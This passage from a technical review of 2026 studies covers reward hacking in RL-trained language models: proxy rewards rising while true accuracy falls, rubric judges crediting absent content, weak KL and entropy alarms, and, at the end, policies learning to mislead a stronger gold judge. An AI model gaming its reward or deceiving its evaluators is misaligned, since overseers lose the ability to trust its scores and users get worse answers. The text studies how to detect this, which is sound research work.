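The calibration is a bigger problem because it assumes that proxy and true reward move together in the first tenth of training, roughly the first 48 steps. In this run, accuracy on a held-out set of 84 questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45, while the proxy rose. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls during calibration, α is negative, and later losses of true reward reduce the gap. With α = −2, a proxy gain of 1.0 and a fall of 0.3 in true reward give a gap of 0.4, the same as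 in the healthy example above. The paper does not report α, so we cannot tell how much this affected the final figure.

The gap between two rewards can be measured without calibration if both use the same scale. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on the score from a judging model, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen quirk, such as praising itself. The difference between the average reward with the bonus and the average without it is therefore half the share of responses with the quirk. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, and the score without the bonus then fell or levelled off.

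Even this cleaner gap does not measure how much harm was done. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised the starting score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Whether the usual measures would have raised an alarm

Sahoo and Shenk report KL from the reference at only three points, all early in the run: 0.0009 at step 15, 0.0020 at step 30 and 0.0073 at step 45. They don't give the unit, but if the values are per token, the last is about 1 nat for a response of 136 tokens. That is far below the roughly 10 nats at which OpenAI's RLHF runs typically began to lose true performance, yet accuracy had already fallen by a third. KL had grown nearly eightfold, but it was still so low that a fixed threshold would have been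 unlikely to detect the problem.

The paper does not report entropy or within-prompt reward variance. The variance could easily have looked healthy, because responses with different numbers of citations get different scores whether or not they answer the question.

Two simpler measurements, the share of responses that reach the token limit and the share that contain an answer line, would have revealed the problem without needing the correct answers. The share with an answer line fell from 90 to 11 per cent. Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score for how lawyerly a response looks, but it uses the same three features as the proxy and depends almost entirely on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

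### When a judge with a rubric supplies the reward

The legal proxy was deliberately crude. A more realistic reward comes from a language model that checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on medical prompts that had about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts that were not in the training data. The training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers, and the stronger judge's score was used as the gold score.

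In this medical experiment, gold reward rose at first, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, and then fell to an average of 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a second experiment, on science questions, gold reward fell much further, from 67.5 per cent to about 46. The medical decline is small, and comparing the highest of many noisy scores with a later average exaggerates it slightly. The science decline is too large to be explained this way, but each experiment was run only once.

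Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain the divergence, since it would shift a whole curve up or down without bending it. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could bend the curve.

Entropy would have given little warning here either. On the science questions it averaged 0.295 over steps 300 to 600, well above Verma's alarm threshold of 0.10. It looks low only compared with the 0.347 average in a run that left out a random half of the criteria at each step. Leaving out criteria also reduced the fall in gold reward from 21.5 to 16.4 points. Response length was the clearer sign, as in the legal run, because every response to the science questions reached the length limit late in training.

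Judges can give credit for things a response does not contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 70 per cent. When they trained models with these two judges, reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

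*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also trained a policy on medical prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The score from a panel of three stronger judges improved much less than the training reward and then levelled off. On a separate HealthBench test, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its earlier gain but staying above its starting point.

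Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning signal that does not require a stronger judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric added to its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap estimates the KL divergence between the policy with and without the rubric, and it shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas KL from the reference has no such turning point.

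A stronger judge does not correct a flawed rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a more accurate training judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together, which would normally indicate a healthy run. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts. But when the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and only 9 per cent was on avoiding errors or other faults.

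A policy can also learn to mislead the gold judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained against judges that reason before scoring with policies trained against judges that don't. With the non-reasoning judges, the training score approached its maximum of 9 while the gold judge's score fell, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. When the training judges reasoned first, the gold judge's score rose too, but only because the policies had learned to write responses that misled the gold judge as well.
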